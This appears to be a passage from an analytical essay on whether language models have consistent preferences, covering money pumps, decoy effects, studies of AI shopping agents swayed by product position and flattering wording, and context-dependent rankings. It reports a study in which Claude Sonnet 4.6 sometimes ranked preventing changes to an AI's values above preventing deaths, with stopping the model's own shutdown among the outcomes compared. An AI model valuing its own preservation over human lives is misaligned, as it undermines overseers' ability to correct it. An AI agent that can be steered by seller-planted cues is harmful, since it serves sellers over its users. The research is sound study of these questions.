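If you reached the last offer, you would take C. So the second offer is a choice between B and C, and you would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. If you prefer A to B by more than $20, you pay the $20. You could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but given your preferences, you would have accepted the second.

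One reply is that you could decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan, even though you would have to turn down C at the end when you prefer it to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this because it assumes that only the outcomes still available should affect a choice. Defenders of resolute choice deny that assumption. Another reply is that nobody is likely to make such offers. The book accepts this but treats it as irrelevant, because its argument is about whether the preferences are rational, not whether they are costly in practice. The likely cost matters more to anyone who delegates purchases to a model.

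Random choice also weakens the connection between cycles and losses. Suppose a chooser ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the better option only 90% of the time. A trader who keeps offering the three swaps in order will complete the loop after about 12 offers on average, because the chooser occasionally swaps A for C by mistake. In a cycle like that of the three flats, where the chooser accepts each swap 66% of the time, a full loop takes about 4.5 offers. Both figures assume that the fees are too small to affect the odds. A model that loses money this way may therefore have a consistent ranking but choose too noisily.

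### Exploiting a chooser through the menu

A chooser whose preferences between pairs never form a cycle may still be inconsistent on larger menus. In *Categorize Then Choose*, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) prove that every violation of the Weak Axiom involves at least one of two failures. Either choices between pairs form a cycle, or an option that beats each of the others in pairs loses when they all appear together. They had students choose from every possible menu that could be formed from four plans, each of which paid €48 over nine months. Among the 102 students whose payments depended on their choices, 50% showed the second failure and 16.7% showed cycles. A test that used only pairs would have identified 17 of the 54 students who violated the Weak Axiom.

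A seller can exploit the menu effect by controlling which options appear. Under pairwise normalization, for example, adding a decoy, which the seller does not need to sell, can make the buyer choose an option they would reject if the seller offered only the two main options. The buyer loses the difference in value between those two options once per purchase, whereas a money pump can continue indefinitely. But the seller could turn this reversal into a money pump by charging the buyer to swap options while the decoy is listed, then removing the decoy and charging them to swap back.

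If a chooser uses divisive normalization with one value per option, a seller can't reverse the chooser's ranking. But the seller can add a good option, which makes the chooser's errors more common, and profit from those errors.

Adding an option doesn't always harm the chooser. Manzini and Mariotti prove that, for a chooser who first rules out whole categories, adding an option worse than the original choice can never improve the result and may make it worse. Under attribute-based rules, however, a decoy could also steer the chooser towards the better option, so the effect depends heavily on who decides which options to offer.

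Experiments on AI shopping agents mostly keep the products the same and change how they appear. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models pages of eight products in random positions. All three favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, a product's odds of being chosen were about 3.4 times as high in the top row as in the bottom row. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. When another AI system rewrote a product's description to attract these shoppers, the product gained 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share on average, depending on the model.

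People also respond to presentation, but less strongly than models do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 30 people chose between the same pairs of products as the models. Persuasive labels shifted their choices by 9.9 percentage points and the order of the products by 4 points. The effects on models were often several times as large.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such influence in money. They added a sentence to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until models chose it only half the time. For each of six sentences, models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset this effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

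Some of this influence is reasonable, because a claim that 10,000 customers bought a product is information. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" had one of the largest premiums over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which means the same thing. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a speaker's choice of wording can itself be informative, but that is a weak justification here because a seller has a reason to use the flattering version whatever the product is like. Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of sentences only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

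### Whether choices reveal preferences

Fitted utilities can predict a model's choices well but still be a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains were about saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was about political policies. The 28 sets of utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

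The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models, which did not see the promise, judged which entry was better. The table compares this change with others the researchers tried.

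| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferred outcomes had little or no effect. The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Larger gaps in utility did not increase the effect, nor did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

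These results are good evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as incentives in tasks like these, but weaker evidence that the models lack preferences. A conscientious translator works equally hard for clients with good and bad causes, and training a model to answer every request well could have the same effect. The appeal to do well, which made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, may also have worked as an instruction about what to write rather than as motivation.

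Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This may be true of the effort a model puts into tasks, but an AI agent also affects the world by choosing between actions, and the utilities predict those choices. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

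Preferences may also vary with the task a model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes in pairs, including averting a death, receiving money and stopping the model's own shutdown. The models compared the same pairs with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They reasoned briefly before each choice and saw every pair 20 times in each context, 10 times in each order.

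The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a death there below preventing changes to an AI's values when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions in the news, Reddit and no-task contexts.

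Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes. With "no change" set at zero, an outcome with a utility of 2 is worth two with a utility of 1. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This probably overstates the real change, because sampling error alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest, and ratios become unstable when one utility is close to zero.

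A parallel experiment on judgements about countries provides better evidence that the task matters. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance.

A model writing a Reddit post might choose what a Reddit user would favour, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. If the context changes the question from "which is better?" to "which would this writer choose?", the two answers don't conflict, just as Sen's guest doesn't contradict herself. Either way, changing the task or the persona is different from changing the menu of options.

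### Three readings of the evidence

These findings can be interpreted in at least three ways, which have different consequences for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and model welfare (whether things can go well or badly for the models).

| Reading | Prediction | Use in alignment | Use in model welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy utility | A change of task alters only close choices, and at random | One careful measurement covers every use | The ranking is some evidence of what the model wants |
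| Preferences indexed by context | Rankings shift in the same way whenever a context returns | Measure preferences in each context of use | Ask in the situation concerned, or rely on preferences that hold across contexts |
| No preferences beyond the responses | Utilities predict answers to similar questions and little else | Test the behaviour of concern directly | The ranking is not evidence of what the model wants |

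A single noisy utility explains the high accuracy on held-out choices, the strong agreement between contexts and the low cycle rates in the largest models. It can also accommodate divisive normalization if the noise can vary with the menu. But it does not explain why the shifts between contexts are systematic. In the experiment on countries, all five models leaned more than usual towards the Global South when writing a video script, and more than usual towards the Global North when they had no stated task. Random errors would be unlikely to push every model in the same direction.

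Preferences indexed by context would explain both the stable core and these shifts, and the persona experiments with probes fit this account. But if every prompt counts as a new context, no choices could contradict the account, and it becomes as empty as unlimited redescription. Researchers would need to define the contexts in advance and show that they help predict choices. For example, utilities fitted to one set of news-writing prompts should predict choices in differently worded news-writing prompts better than utilities fitted to Reddit prompts do. The menu should not count as part of the context, because then a decoy could never reveal an inconsistency.

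The strongest form of the view that models have no preferences beyond their responses is probably wrong, because preferences carried over to advice and refusals. Steering Gemma's activations also changed which task it chose, so at least some choices depend on an internal state that researchers can manipulate. The view does correctly predict that preferred outcomes won't improve a model's writing.

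The evidence on choices best fits a stable core of preferences with details that depend on context, as long as we don't assume that these preferences also govern effort. An exchange rate from a bare questionnaire, whether alarming or reassuring, may therefore disappear when the model is doing real work. Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings from the no-task condition differed more from the rest than those from any other context except Reddit, so the usual practice of measuring preferences without a task does not provide a neutral baseline.

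For model welfare, the same evidence favours giving more weight to preferences that hold across contexts. If a model avoids a kind of task in one setting and accepts it in another, neither choice obviously shows what the model really wants. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that the missing incentive effect may also mean that models don't have pleasant or unpleasant experiences in these circumstances. That inference is weak, because a person can be glad of an outcome without working any harder for it.
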